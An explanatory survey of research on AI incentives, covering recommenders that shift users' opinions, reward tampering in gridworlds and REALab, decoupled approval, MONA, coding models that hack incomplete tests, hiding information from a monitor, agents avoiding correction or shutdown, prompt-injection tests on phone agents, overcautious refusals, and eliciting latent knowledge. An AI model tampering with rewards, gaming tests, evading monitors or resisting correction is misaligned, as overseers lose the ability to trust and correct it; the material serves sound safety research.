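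A variable has a response incentive if every optimal policy would change its decision in response to some change in the variable. The test is again to remove the useless information links, but then to check for a directed path from the variable to the decision.

Everitt and colleagues give the example of a university that predicts applicants' grades from their gender and high school. They assume that race affects which school someone attends, the school affects later grades, and gender does not affect grades. The predictor then has a response incentive on race, which is not one of its inputs, but none on gender, which is. Removing high school from the inputs removes the incentive on race. In other cases, designers may want a response incentive, such as one on a shutdown button.

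### Adding the goal

The recommender's diagram contains the proxy but not the goal, so it cannot show whether influencing the user is harmful. For example, a language-teaching app that maximizes test scores has an instrumental control incentive on its users' vocabulary, as its designers intend.

To look for Goodhart failure, we have to add the goal as a node. Suppose that the goal is how much the posts are worth to the user, and that he is more likely to click on worthwhile posts:

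posts → worth to the user → clicks
posts → later opinions → clicks

The second line is a side path, so the graph allows an incentive on every variable along it, including his opinions. If the goal were to interest people in wildlife, the later opinions would be part of the goal, so the path would no longer be a side path.

An incentive analysis can also miss harm. The health ministry that moved nurses from treatment to vaccination had no instrumental control incentive on treatment, because the number of treated children did not affect the number of vaccinations, but treatment still fell. The incentive test finds the variables that an optimizer might use. To find the variables that the optimizer might damage, an analyst also has to follow the arrows from the decision to the goal.

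### Rewarding predicted clicks

Everitt and colleagues propose rewarding the recommender for predicted clicks instead of actual ones. A separately trained model predicts whether the user, with his original opinions, would click on each post. His later opinions no longer have an arrow to the utility, so the recommender has no instrumental control incentive on them. It still has an instrumental control incentive on the predicted clicks, so it still tries to find posts that he would like. In the panda example, it shows cats because that gives 0.97 predicted clicks rather than 0.66.

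The remedy depends on how the developers train the model. Suppose they use records from an older version of the site that offered everyone five panda posts. The average user saw 1 + 0.4 × 4 = 2.6 panda links and clicked on 2 of them, so the recorded click rate is 77%. Because the records already include the effect of the earlier change in users' opinions, the new recommender would predict more clicks for pandas than for cats and show pandas again, even though its diagram contains no incentive to change those opinions. Everitt and colleagues suggest training the model to predict the clicks that each post would get if the site offered it alone. The click rate for a first panda link is 40%, so the recommender would then make the right choice.

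According to the comment with the panda example, this wastes most of the available data. A site usually has to combine click records from many similar users to learn one person's opinions, which makes it hard to separate opinions before the posts from opinions after them.

The remedy also uses the user's original opinions as the standard for judging posts. This protects someone who would regret becoming obsessed with pandas, but it shows only cat posts to someone who would have been glad to discover pandas.

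### Influence without an incentive

Armstrong and Gorman object that the remedy removes less influence than it seems to. In their example, a mobile game chooses an opponent for each new player to sell as many expensive items as possible. Two of the swords on sale are equally good, but one is flashier and costs more. A player who loses to someone with the flashy sword overrates it and buys one. If the game instead predicts purchases from his original ranking of the swords, the prediction is that he will buy the cheaper one whichever opponent he meets, so choosing an opponent who has the flashy sword no longer increases predicted sales of expensive items.

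But the player also learns about the game from the match, and the remedy lets this knowledge affect the predicted purchases. Suppose that opponents with flashy swords also use more of the other items on sale. A player who has seen more items buys more of them, even if his ranking of the swords has not changed. The game would then choose opponents with flashy swords because players learn about more items from them, and players would still overrate the sword.

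Everitt and colleagues agreed in a reply that an agent can influence a variable as a side effect, and said they had added "instrumental" to the name "control incentive" to make this clear. A further reply described the problem as more dangerous than a side effect, because if the variable and the utility carry information about each other, the agent can learn to behave as if it were manipulating the variable on purpose.

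One could extend the remedy to the player's knowledge, and then to any other channel that is found. Each extension also makes the game worse at selling things, and the commenter notes that choosing opponents at random would have the same effect more simply.

### Path-specific objectives

Predicted clicks are a special case of a more general method. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, call part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to say what we want for it and if deliberate influence on it can easily do harm. A user's political views may be an example. A designer who does not want to rank political views can still try to remove the agent's reason to change them:

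1. Divide the state of the world into a delicate part, such as opinions, and the rest, such as how often the user visits.
2. Choose a default policy and estimate how the delicate part would develop under it.
3. For each action that the agent considers, calculate the reward as if the delicate part followed this default course while everything else responded to the action.
4. Train the agent to maximize this calculated reward.

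The delicate part responds to the agent's actions as usual, and the agent can see the new situation before its next decision. The default course in the calculation, however, must not depend on the agent's current action, even indirectly.

Farquhar and colleagues consider three ways to estimate the default. The most principled is to simulate a policy that the designer trusts. If that is too difficult, the designer can use a rule for how opinions normally change, or hold opinions at their present values, as the fixed model of the user does. Holding them fixed works best when they would have changed little. If an election is about to change what everyone wants to read, the recommender needs one of the other two defaults.

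Real-world experiments generally cannot measure these path-specific effects beyond a single time step. A good recommendation today may bring the user back tomorrow, which leads to more clicks that the designer wants to count. But the extra visits also expose the user to more posts that change his opinions, and the designer wants to exclude the clicks that result from those changes. No experiment can make the same user both return, to include the first effect, and stay away, to exclude the second. The two effects can be separated in a simulation or by a calculation based on strong enough assumptions.

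Farquhar and colleagues first tested the method in a small artificial world. An agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. A long path gives a reward of 1. A short path gives 10, but a person is standing in the way, and the agent can push the person into a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person and gets 10. An agent with a path-specific objective calculates its rewards as if the person stayed on the path, so it takes the long way and gets 1. If the designer had thought to penalise pushing by 11, the ordinary agent's behaviour would have scored −1 and the other agent's would still have scored 1.

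They also gave the agent a 10% chance of acting at random at each step. When it accidentally pushed the person into the river, it took the short path. The agent did not use the person's position as a means, but nothing in its objective would make it help the person out of the river.

### Drifting preferences in a simulation

Their second experiment used a simulated recommender that Krueger, Maharaj and Leike built in 2020, with ten types of user and ten types of article. Users who clicked became more likely to return, and everyone became more interested in the topics they saw. Small neural networks learned to recommend articles, and every ten steps the program replaced the worst networks with copies of the best. This selection rewarded networks for making their users more predictable.

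Farquhar and colleagues treated preferences as delicate but loyalty as something the recommender could legitimately build. When they scored the networks with path-specific objectives, preferences drifted less over 2,000 steps, accuracy barely fell, and loyalty changed about as much as before. All three kinds of default had similar effects, and each added less than 15% to the training time.

Preferences still drifted, somewhat even when the program chose articles at random. In this simulation, seeing a topic makes people like it more, and an accurate recommender shows them the same topics repeatedly. Removing the incentive therefore reduced the drift but could not stop it.

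Farquhar and colleagues conclude that their method is safe only if the delicate part is also "stable", which means that actions not intended to influence it are unlikely to do harm. The method suits variables that resemble files protected by a program that makes people type a sentence before deleting them, which prevents accidents but doesn't stop someone who wants the files gone. It fails if, for example, the posts that a user finds most interesting also happen to radicalize him. The recommender would show them because they are interesting, and would keep showing them as his views changed because its objective ignores such changes.

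An example of accidental harm is enough to show that something is unstable, but showing that it is stable is much harder. Farquhar and colleagues point out that earlier proposals, including several against reward tampering, also need to assume stability but don't acknowledge it.

The simulation assumed the drift, so none of this is evidence that real recommenders change what people want. Everitt and colleagues also use manipulation only as an example. Farquhar and colleagues cite a 2014 experiment by Kramer, Guillory and Hancock on the spread of emotions through social networks, but a change of mood is different from a lasting change of taste. Click records alone would not settle the question. If someone clicks on more and more panda posts, his tastes may have changed, or the recommender may be showing him more of what he always liked. A better test would randomly assign users to different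 recommenders and later survey their opinions off the site.

### Diagrams in an agent's prompt

*Enhancing LLM Agent Safety via Causal Influence Prompting* (Hahm, Jin and colleagues, 2025) gives causal influence diagrams to the agents themselves, which are language models that operate phones and run code. Before starting a task, the model draws a diagram of its possible actions, what may happen, and the outcomes that matter, including harms such as a loss of privacy. A program checks the diagram for loops and other errors. The model then receives the diagram as text, with instructions to find its current place in it and think about the consequences before acting. It can update the diagram after each step.

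One of the tests, RedCode-Exec, contains 4,050 cases in which someone asks the agent to run or write harmful code. Hahm and colleagues compared their method with a prompt that tells the agent to put safety first:

| Model | Refusals: safety prompt | Refusals: diagram | Successful attacks: safety prompt | Successful attacks: diagram |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 30.8% | 46.9% | 54.2% | 41.8% |
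| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 26.0% | 48.2% | 45.7% | 33.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 42.3% | 50.7% | 42.9% | 37.5% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 22.3% | 34.8% | 59.9% | 52.1% |

The diagrams helped every model, but at least a third of the attacks still succeeded. The difference was larger on a set of 35 risky phone tasks, where GPT-4o refused 80% with the diagram and about 26% with a prompt that asked it to list the risks first. If it could not update the diagram during the task, it refused only 37%. In one task, the user asks the agent to follow a friend's suggestion in a text message, and the messages turn out to be about planning a theft, which a diagram drawn beforehand cannot include. Updating made almost no difference on RedCode-Exec, where the danger is usually visible from the start.

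The method roughly triples the cost of each action. It also made agents more cautious on some harmless tasks. For example, they asked permission before opening a text message. The models date from 2024, so the figures may not apply to current models.

It isn't clear how much of the improvement comes from the causal arrows. The model does not test its diagram for incentives, and it writes the harms into the diagram as outcomes to avoid, which may help even without the arrows. The main experiments compare the diagram with shorter safety prompts. Comparing it with an equally detailed list of risks, updated just as often but without arrows, would show whether the causal structure matters.

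The diagram's reliability also depends on the model that draws it. In ten of the phone tasks, the agent encounters a message with an attacker's hidden instructions, such as an order to transfer money. GPT-4o resisted one of these attacks without the diagram and seven with it, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet went from seven to all ten. But even with the diagram, Gemini 1.5 Pro resisted only one and Qwen2.5-72B only three. Hahm and colleagues found that these two models sometimes added incorrect nodes to the diagram after reading the attacker's message.

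## Reward tampering in a gridworld

A recommender can get more clicks by changing its users, and an agent may also be able to raise its reward by changing how people measure its work. Tampering means raising the proxy by changing the measuring channel, which is everything between the goal and the recorded proxy value, such as sensors, raters and the program that computes the reward. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) mentions a biological example from 1954, in which rats that could press a button to stimulate the pleasure centre of their own brains soon forgot to eat and sleep.

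The paper uses causal influence diagrams to find designs that give an agent no reason to tamper. Its running example is a gridworld, a small board on which the agent moves one square at a time and can push rocks and diamonds. The designer wants the agent to bring only diamonds to a goal area.

### Changing the reward function

The intended reward is the goal, and the observed reward is the proxy that the agent receives:

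G = diamonds in the goal area − rocks in the goal area
M = d × diamonds in the goal area + r × rocks in the goal area

The reward parameters d and r can each be 1 or −1. Each has its own square on the board, and stepping on that square flips the parameter's sign. They start with the wrong values, d = −1 and r = 1, so the program rewards rocks. A user stands next to the agent's starting square and corrects both values if the agent passes through the user's square. The designer assumes that the agent will not walk around the user or step on the parameter squares.

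The board has one diamond and two rocks. If all three fit into the goal area, these are the rewards per time step once everything is in place:

| What the agent does | Observed reward | Intended reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Passes the user and collects the diamond | 1 | 1 |
| Avoids the user and collects the rocks | 2 | −2 |
| Avoids the user, sets both parameters to 1 and collects everything | 3 | −1 |

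A standard reinforcement learning agent maximizes the observed reward, so with enough training it will choose the last option. The diagram shows why this is possible:

actions → positions of rocks and diamonds → observed reward
actions → reward parameters → observed reward

The intended reward depends only on the positions, so the second line is a side path. As with the recommender, such a path allows an incentive but doesn't guarantee one. For example, an agent whose reward function already gave the maximum reward in every situation would gain nothing by changing it.

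To the agent, the parameter squares are just squares that affect its reward, because the gridworld's rules don't identify which squares are a reward function. Flipping them is tampering only because the designer meant them to stay as the user set them. Everitt and colleagues therefore define tampering relative to the designer's assumptions about how the reward function will change.

### Judging the future by today's reward function

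Schmidhuber proposed a remedy in 2007, for programs that can rewrite all of their own code. Let S₁, S₂ and so on be the states of the world, and F₁, F₂ and so on the reward functions in force at each time. When a standard agent chooses its first action, it maximizes

F₂(S₂) + F₃(S₃) + …

Schmidhuber's agent instead maximizes

F₁(S₂) + F₁(S₃) + …

This removes the arrows from later reward functions to the agent's objective. The agent also cannot change F₁, because F₁ was in place before the agent chose.

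However, the objective still changes over time, because the second action maximizes reward according to F₂. An agent might spend a while bringing rocks to the goal area and then, after a correction, push them out to make room for diamonds. Its response depends on whether it plans for such changes.

Suppose that it does. If it passes the user, it will later collect the diamond, which is worth −1 according to its current reward function. If it avoids the user, it will collect two rocks, which are worth 2. So it walks around the user. The diagram contains this path:

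first action → second reward function → second action → later state → reward according to the first function

This agent does not touch the parameter squares, because its only reason to influence the reward function is to keep it as it is. But that function is wrong, and the agent gets an intended reward of −2, worse than the −1 of the standard agent, which tampers openly. It also avoids the user, which breaks one of the designer's assumptions and so is still tampering. If the reward function were right, the same behaviour would be useful because the agent would protect the function from accidents.

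The other version chooses each action as if its current reward function will never change, even though it will follow whatever function is in force at the time. It therefore gains nothing by avoiding a correction. In the gridworld, the agent sets out to collect rocks, passes through the user's square because it is on the way, and then collects the diamond.

This good result depends on where the user stands. The agent has no reason to avoid or seek correction, so if the user stood in a far corner, the agent would collect the rocks.

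Designers may not always choose between the versions deliberately. Everitt and colleagues cite analyses suggesting that some variants of SARSA, an on-policy algorithm, naturally plan for such changes, while off-policy algorithms such as Q-learning may ignore them.

### Learning the intended function

In direct learning, the agent maximizes the intended reward. It doesn't know the intended reward function, so it treats the user's actions as evidence about that function. The diagram has no arrow from this evidence to the reward. The evidence affects the reward only through what the agent does next, so the agent's only reason to influence the evidence is to make it more informative.

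Suppose the agent thinks the user is equally likely to want diamonds and no rocks, or rocks and no diamonds. If it doesn't ask, the diamond is worth 1 or −1 and the two rocks are worth 2 or −2, so everything it could collect is worth 0 on average. If it visits the user first, it collects one diamond in the first case and two rocks in the second, which is worth 1.5 on average. It therefore goes to the user as soon as possible, even if the user stands in a far corner.

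The agent never observes the intended reward, so it cannot learn from experience how the user's behaviour relates to it, and the designer has to specify that relation. If the designer's model treated the user's corrections as random, the agent would gain nothing by visiting the user and would ignore the corrections. Designers commonly assume that users act more or less rationally in pursuit of what they want, but this assumption does not hold for evidence the agent has corrupted. The agent might also go too far in seeking information, for example by forcefully interrogating the user.

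Another approach avoids specifying this relation. The agent maximizes the reward function that the user would have installed if the agent had followed a fixed, safe policy. In the gridworld, the safe policy is to walk to the user and stay there. An agent that has learned how the user makes corrections can work out that the user would then have installed a reward for diamonds, so it collects the diamond. The agent's actual actions cannot affect this counterfactual reward function, much as the recommender could not affect the default course of its users' opinions.

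This works only if the agent can learn how corrections come about, and if they come about the same way in the imagined world as in the real one. The calculation can also take a lot of computation. And the agent may ignore a correction that the user would not have made under the safe policy. For example, if the user saw the agent break a vase and changed the reward function to protect vases, the agent could disregard the change, because the safe policy would not have broken the vase.

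In both approaches, the agent can prepare for corrections it expects. Everitt and colleagues suggest combining these approaches with the design in which the agent ignores later changes, so that it ignores changes to the learning process itself. The user could then replace the learning process if it went wrong, without the agent resisting.

### Changing what the reward function sees

An agent can also tamper with the inputs to the reward function rather than the function itself. For example, a self-driving car might discover a fault in its GPS receiver that makes the car appear to have arrived, and stop driving.

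In a second gridworld, the agent and the reward function share a view of only four squares. The reward function counts the diamonds that it sees in the goal area. By stepping on a certain square, the agent can add a fake diamond to the view, like a small picture taped to a camera lens. The fakes move with the agent, so it can cover the whole view with them, walk to the goal area and receive more reward than real diamonds would bring. The parameters that describe how the view depends on the world get their own node:

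actions → positions of rocks and diamonds → view → observed reward
actions → camera parameters → view → observed reward

The second line is again a side path. Protecting the reward function would not help, because the function is correct and never changes. In this world, tampering makes it harder for the agent to find its way, because the agent also navigates by the camera it covers. If the reward function had a camera of its own, the agent could cover that one and still see.

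One remedy is to base the reward on the whole history of actions and views, so that it can depend on how the agent reached its present view. In the gridworld, the reward function could give a reward only if the agent takes one step up, steps to the right and then stops. A reward function of this kind exists whenever some fixed policy reliably does the task. It removes the agent's incentive to use the side path, though it leaves every arrow in the causal diagram in place.

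That is of little practical use, because a designer who knew the right moves could program them directly. A useful reward function would have to recognize success however the agent achieved it, which again requires telling real diamonds from fake ones. A history also can't stop the agent from replacing the reward function, because the old function can't penalize anything once it is gone.

In 2012, Hibbard proposed computing the reward from the agent's beliefs about the world instead of from the view. The view then affects the reward only as evidence for those beliefs. An agent that has covered its lens with fake diamonds can clear it by trying to add a fifth picture, which removes them all. To predict what it will see after clearing the lens, the agent must keep track of where the real diamonds are. If its beliefs track the real diamonds, the fakes don't increase its reward.

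The agent could now try to change the model that forms its beliefs. Suppose one model represents 90% confidence in the first of two states as (0.9, 0.1), and another represents it as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function designed for the first model would treat the other model's output as 90% confidence in the second state. So the designer must again choose between an agent that plans for changes to its model, which may have a reason to prevent even improvements, and one that ignores them, which has no such reason.

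Belief-based rewards also require that the reward function can read the agent's beliefs correctly, and that what the agent sees sometimes reveals whether it has done the task. For the gridworld, Everitt and colleagues conclude that a suitable reward function exists. They do not show how to find one when the beliefs are the internal state of a large neural network.

### What the assumptions leave out

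The results about reward functions rely on three assumptions:

- The reward function is private, meaning that it affects the world only through the agent's actions.
- It is uninformative, meaning that it says nothing about how the world will respond to actions.
- It is state-based, meaning that rewards depend on the state of the world and not on later settings of the reward function.

The agent that ignores later changes needs only the first and third. For direct learning, the assumptions apply to the user's data instead.

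Privacy is probably the hardest assumption to guarantee. Suppose a company's engineers can read the agent's reward function and will shut the agent down if they don't like the function. The function affects the world through the engineers, so even an agent that ignores later changes to it would have a reason to replace it with a harmless-looking one, because avoiding shutdown would let the agent achieve more by its current standard. The second assumption could fail if the user's reaction to a changed reward function would reveal something useful about the environment. A reward function that gave points for staying unchanged would violate the third.

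Even if every assumption holds, the reward function can be bad. If the user mistakenly sets the parameters to reward rocks, an agent with no reason to tamper will collect rocks. Similarly, a language model can pad its answers to get a higher score from a reward model without altering that model. Everitt and colleagues exclude this problem from their analysis. They also describe the gridworld in terms of agents that already act optimally, and leave tests with trained agents to later work.

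### Rewards made of blocks

*REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a simulated 3D world that DeepMind researchers had already built for such tests. A program stores each reward as the distance between two blocks, and the agent has to read it from them because there is no separate channel for rewards. But the agent can also push the blocks or carry them away. Moving one block corrupts only the next reading, while moving the other corrupts all later ones.

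In the main task, small apples are worth 1 each. A large apple behind a locked door is worth 10 and ends the episode. A standard agent ignored the apples, went straight to the blocks and carried them off, because moving them changed the reading far more than any apple could.

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) tested a remedy in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*. The agent learns from approval, a score for a single action that already takes its later consequences into account, so it only has to maximize the next score. This short-sightedness, or myopia, removes any reason to walk across the room to reach the blocks. But the agent still has an incentive to move a block within reach, because moving it raises the next reading.

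Decoupling deals with that case by having the agent draw two actions independently from the same policy at each step. The agent carries out one and receives a score for the other. Suppose that picking up an apple deserves a score of 1 and moving a block deserves 0, but that moving a block adds 10 to the next score the agent reads. Ordinary approval gives 1 for the apple and 10 for the block. With decoupling, an agent that moves the block half the time reads 1 + 5 = 6 on average when it asks about the apple, and 0 + 5 = 5 when it asks about the block. The apple scores 1 higher on average, which is the correct difference. In causal terms, there is no longer an arrow from the scored action to the corruption.

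The proof assumes that tampering adds the same amount to every score. If moving the block raised only the scores for moving the block, the agent would read 1 for the apple and an average of 5 for the block, and it would learn to tamper. If it moved the block only 5% of the time, that average would be 0.5, and the apple would still score higher. Uesato and colleagues suspect that their method can work in such cases if tampering is rare enough, but they leave the analysis to later work.

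They counted an episode as tampering if the reading ever differed from the true value by more than 10:

| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradients | 18% | 13.4 |
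| Decoupled approval, policy gradients | 6% | 13.7 |
| Secure reward that the agent cannot change | 6% | 14.8 |

The agent with a secure reward had nothing to gain from the blocks, so its 6% shows how often an agent disturbs them by accident. The better decoupled agent disturbed them no more often. Most of the improvement over the standard agent came from replacing rewards with approval, before decoupling was added. Part of that improvement may be due to better feedback rather than myopia, because the approval scores came from a network that had learned the task with secure access to the true rewards. A human supervisor might not know the value of each action nearly as well.

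The penalty for detected tampering failed. The detector stopped 98% of the episodes of a standard agent that had not trained against it. But an agent trained with the penalty learned to move each block a little at a time, and tampered undetected in 46% of episodes.

### Approval that ignores outcomes

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma et al., 2025) applies the combination of short-sighted training and far-sighted approval to language models. The name stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. An ordinary agent learns to maximize its immediate reward plus all later rewards. MONA replaces the later rewards with an overseer's estimate of how useful each action will be later. The overseer must make this estimate without seeing how the action turns out.

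The causal influence diagram for MONA has no arrow from later states and rewards to the objective of the current action, so the agent has no instrumental control incentive on them. It still has one on the immediate reward and the overseer's approval, so it could gain by misleading the overseer about what it is doing now.

In one experiment, a version of Gemini 1.5 Flash first writes tests for a programming problem and then writes code that has to pass them. The tests earn a reward for being valid and correct, but not for being thorough. Suppose thorough and easy tests both earn 1 at the first step, passing them earns another 1, and the model's code passes thorough tests 60% of the time and easy ones always. Under ordinary training, thorough tests then earn an average total of 1.6 and easy ones earn 2. Under MONA, the reward from the second step does not count towards the choice of tests,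 so thorough tests become the better choice if the overseer scores them even slightly higher.

This is roughly what happened over ten training runs with each method. Ordinary training produced tests that were correct but far too simple. The model earned high rewards, but its code did poorly on separate, high-quality tests. The MONA model earned less reward but wrote much better code.

In another task, a model judges loan applications while a monitor checks its notes for mentions of the applicant's nationality. Under ordinary training, the model learned to hide the nationality in its notes. The third task is a gridworld in which an agent can block a camera and then score twice for what should count once. Farquhar and colleagues report that ordinary training led to tampering or evasion in all three tasks and that MONA did not.

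They also found that such plans can return if the approval depends on outcomes. An overseer who rated the tests after seeing the code pass would rate easy tests higher, which would restore the arrow from later results to the first choice.

MONA does not help when a single action is enough to tamper. In REALab, the short-sighted agents without decoupling still tampered in 18% or 26% of episodes, mostly when their route to the apples took them close to a block. Decoupled approval addresses this weakness, so the two methods could complement each other.

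An agent trained with MONA cannot learn a good plan that its overseer fails to appreciate. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a move against Lee Sedol that experts first took for a blunder and later recognized as brilliant. An overseer would have had no reason to approve of it. Farquhar and colleagues presented MONA as preparation for more capable systems and did not recommend it for those of early 2025, whose possible harms they considered limited.

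### Coding models and incomplete tests

Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, studied how a language model comes to tamper when nothing in its training discourages it. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder-14B-Instruct on about 3,200 programming problems. The reward was the share of tests that a program passed, but the test software had three weaknesses that let a program appear to pass without solving the problem. A complete version of the tests, which the model never trained on in the main experiment, measured the goal. A program counted as a "hack" if it scored at least 80% on the incomplete tests and less than 10% on the complete ones.

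At first the model improved on both measures. The pass rate on the complete tests peaked at 49% after about 100 training steps and then fell to 12%, while the pass rate on the incomplete tests, on which the training reward was based, rose steadily to 86%. By the end, about 65% of the model's programs were hacks.

With the same training, hacks made up 8% of the programs from a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters and 48% of those from one with 7 billion. Models of 7 to 8 billion parameters from other families reached similar rates, so the result is not specific to Qwen.

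The researchers also questioned the model throughout training about a fixed set of programs. They asked whether each program solved its problem, whether an incomplete set of tests would accept it, and how it could pass without being correct. The model's answers to the first question improved after about 27 steps, to the second after 47, and to the third after 103. Hacks did not stay above 25% of its programs until about step 164. The answers could also serve as a warning of later hacking. Among versions of the model with hack rates below 5%, those that did best on the questions had a hack rate of 37% after 20 more steps, compared with 5% for those that did worst.

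At step 180, when about 40% of programs were hacks, Beigi and colleagues copied the model and continued training with different rewards:

| Reward after step 180 | Share of hacks |
| --- | --- |
| Incomplete tests with two of the three weaknesses repaired | 49% to 61%, almost all using the remaining weakness |
| Random numbers | 4% to 7% |
| Complete tests | 6% after 20 steps, then 3% |
| Complete tests for 80 steps, then the original incomplete ones | Back to 25% within 22 steps |

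Repairing some weaknesses therefore mostly changed which weakness the model exploited. The complete tests closed the side path, and the model almost stopped hacking. But it answered the questions about faulty programs nearly as well as before, and it returned to hacking about seven times faster than it had first learned to hack.

The model's good answers are not in themselves a sign of bad intentions. A careful code reviewer also needs to know how a faulty program could pass its tests, and training on complete tests does not penalize a model for knowing this. The quick return of hacking is also to be expected when 3% of programs are still hacks, because training can reinforce them as soon as they earn reward again. A low rate of tampering under a good reward therefore gives developers only weak evidence about what the same model will do after further training with a worse one.

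The researchers planted the three weaknesses themselves, which made hacks easy to count, but the experiment does not show how quickly models find weaknesses that nobody knows about. The researchers also did not try decoupled approval or MONA. Many of these programs need only a single answer to fool the tests, so MONA alone would probably not stop them. An overseer would have to notice the trick when rating the answer.

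## The diamond in the vault and sensors that can be fooled

An overseer can notice a trick only if it leaves a trace in what she sees. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) ask what she can do when an AI knows about a trick and she does not.

In their example, an AI runs a building full of locks, cameras and other devices that protect a diamond. One part of the AI, the predictor, takes a possible plan and predicts what the camera will show. People judge such predicted videos, a second model learns to imitate their judgments, and the AI carries out the plan whose video scores best. Many plans are too complicated for people to follow. One of them might put a picture of the diamond in front of the camera while a thief leaves with the real one. The goal is that the diamond stays, and the proxy is how good the video looks:

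plan → diamond → video
plan → camera → video

The second line of work is eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), the problem of training an AI to report what it knows when people ask. To predict the video correctly, the predictor must somehow represent the fake picture. Unlike designs that remove the incentive to tamper, ELK aims to tell people whether tampering will happen.

### Three sensors and one trick

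The obvious remedy is to add sensors. Suppose that three sensors are each right 90% of the time, their errors are independent, and the prior probability that the diamond is there is 50%. The probability that all three read "present" is 0.9³ = 0.729 if the diamond is there and 0.1³ = 0.001 if it is gone. If all three do read "present", the odds that it is there are 729 to 1.

Now suppose that with probability t, some act sets all three sensors to "present", whether or not the diamond is there. The odds become

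(0.729(1 − t) + t) / (0.001(1 − t) + t)

| Chance of tampering (t) | Odds if all three read "present" | Odds if only two do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 729 to 1 | 9 to 1 |
| 1% | 67 to 1 | 9 to 1 |
| 20% | 4 to 1 | 9 to 1 |

Tampering is a shared cause of all three readings, so their errors are no longer independent. The top of the fraction can't exceed 1 and the bottom can't fall below t, so a unanimous reading never gives odds better than 1/t, however many sensors the act can reach and however accurate they are. That limit is 100 to 1 when t is 1% and 5 to 1 when t is 20%. A sensor that the act can't reach helps much more. If t were 20% but the act could set only two of the three sensors, a unanimous reading would give odds of about 37 to 1.

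At 20%, one dissenting sensor is even reassuring, because the act would have changed that sensor too. (This stops working if the AI learns to leave one sensor alone.)

The chance of tampering also depends on how many plans the AI considers. An honest plan produces three "present" readings at most 73% of the time, and tampering produces them every time, so an AI that maximizes the readings will choose a tampering plan if it finds one. If 1% of possible plans involve tampering, an AI that searches through 100 random plans has a 63% chance of finding at least one.

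Christiano and colleagues think independent sensors are a sensible precaution but don't want to rely on them. They consider it dangerous to need more and more sensors to protect the diamond from its own security system, and a capable enough AI might defeat them all.

### Two networks and two reporters

The proposed alternative is to train a reporter, an extra part of the AI that uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" People can label the answers in simple situations, where they are sure what happened. The hope is that the reporter will then answer correctly in situations that people can't follow.

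To show how this could fail, the report assumes that both the predictor and the people reason with Bayesian networks. A Bayesian network is a graph without loops that gives each variable a probability distribution for every combination of values of its direct causes. Someone who observes some variables can use it to work out how likely different values of the others are. The two networks share the plan and the video but may have different variables in between. For example, the human network may have one variable for the diamond's location, while the predictor's has a variable for what is at each point in space.

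The reporter that people want is a direct translator, which converts the predictor's inferences about each point in space into the human variable. ARC describes learning this mapping between an AI's model of the world and a human's as the core difficulty. A human simulator instead takes only the plan and the predicted video, runs them through a copy of the human network, and gives the answer a person would give.

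| What happens | Direct translator | Human simulator |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The diamond stays in view | Present | Present |
| A thief takes it in front of the camera | Gone | Gone |
| A thief takes it behind a perfect fake picture | Gone | Present |

The training data contain only cases like the first two, so both reporters get perfect scores. If people mislabel some cases in a predictable way, the human simulator scores higher because it copies their mistakes.

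Christiano and colleagues look for remedies by playing a game in which a "builder" proposes a training method and a "breaker" describes a case where it fails. One proposal is to let a person operate the vault, try to fool other people, and then label what really happened. This penalizes a reporter that simulates an ordinary viewer. But a reporter could avoid the penalty by simulating a viewer who checks for every trick a person could think of, and it would still miss tricks that no person could understand.

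Other proposals penalize the reporter for how it calculates its answers. The predictor computes the video last, so a human simulator can't answer until then, while a direct translator can read the diamond's fate from earlier results. This suggests a penalty for relying on late results. The breaker imagines a thief who first makes the camera show the diamond forever and then decides whether to steal it. What people will believe is then settled before the diamond's fate is, so a reporter that stops once it has computed either one can answer faster than an honest reporter. A penalty for complexity fails if the predictor's network is so large that translating it takes a longer description than copying the human network.

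The report does not estimate how likely these failures are. It requires a method to work in the worst case because methods that work on today's systems might stop working on more capable ones without much warning.

### A benchmark for tampered measurements

ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* follows up on how to distinguish predictions that the diamond will stay from predictions that someone will tamper with the cameras. One clue is why the sensors agree. Normally they agree because the diamond is there, but after tampering they agree because something has set them all.

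Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, ran what they describe as the first experiments based on this idea. They built four sets of texts, where each text describes a situation with several yes-or-no measurements. In the trusted part of each set, the measurements always match the truth. The untrusted part also contains "fake positives", where every measurement is positive but the truth is negative. A detector has to tell fake positives from "real positives" without seeing the true labels in training.

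| Dataset | Measurements | Example of a fake positive |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Diamond | A Python program prints a vault's maximum shine, maximum hardness and contents | The diamond is gone, a hard rock is in the vault, and the code has changed the other two outputs |
| Stories | An auditor checks a bank's website, calls the bank and studies the transactions | An AI misses its profit target and forges the evidence |
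| Text properties | A rewritten text contains joy, predictions and a film reference | The condition that should trigger these changes is false, but other instructions produce similar ones |
| Functions | A program passes its tests | A function that should add x and y returns 2x, and the tests only use equal numbers |

The researchers first trained a language model to predict the measurements. Most of their detectors then used a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activations. They trained one probe to distinguish cases where the measurements disagree from trusted cases, hoping that successful tampering produces activations similar to those of failed tampering. They trained another to distinguish trusted positives from untrusted ones, hoping that fake positives look more unusual to the probe than real ones.

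The score was the probability that a detector ranks a random real positive above a random fake one, so guessing gives 0.5. On the diamond programs, these two probes scored 0.93 and 0.91. The detectors did about as well on programs that used kinds of actions left out of training. The paper says in one passage that its best methods did not come close to a probe trained on the true labels, and in another that they almost matched it.

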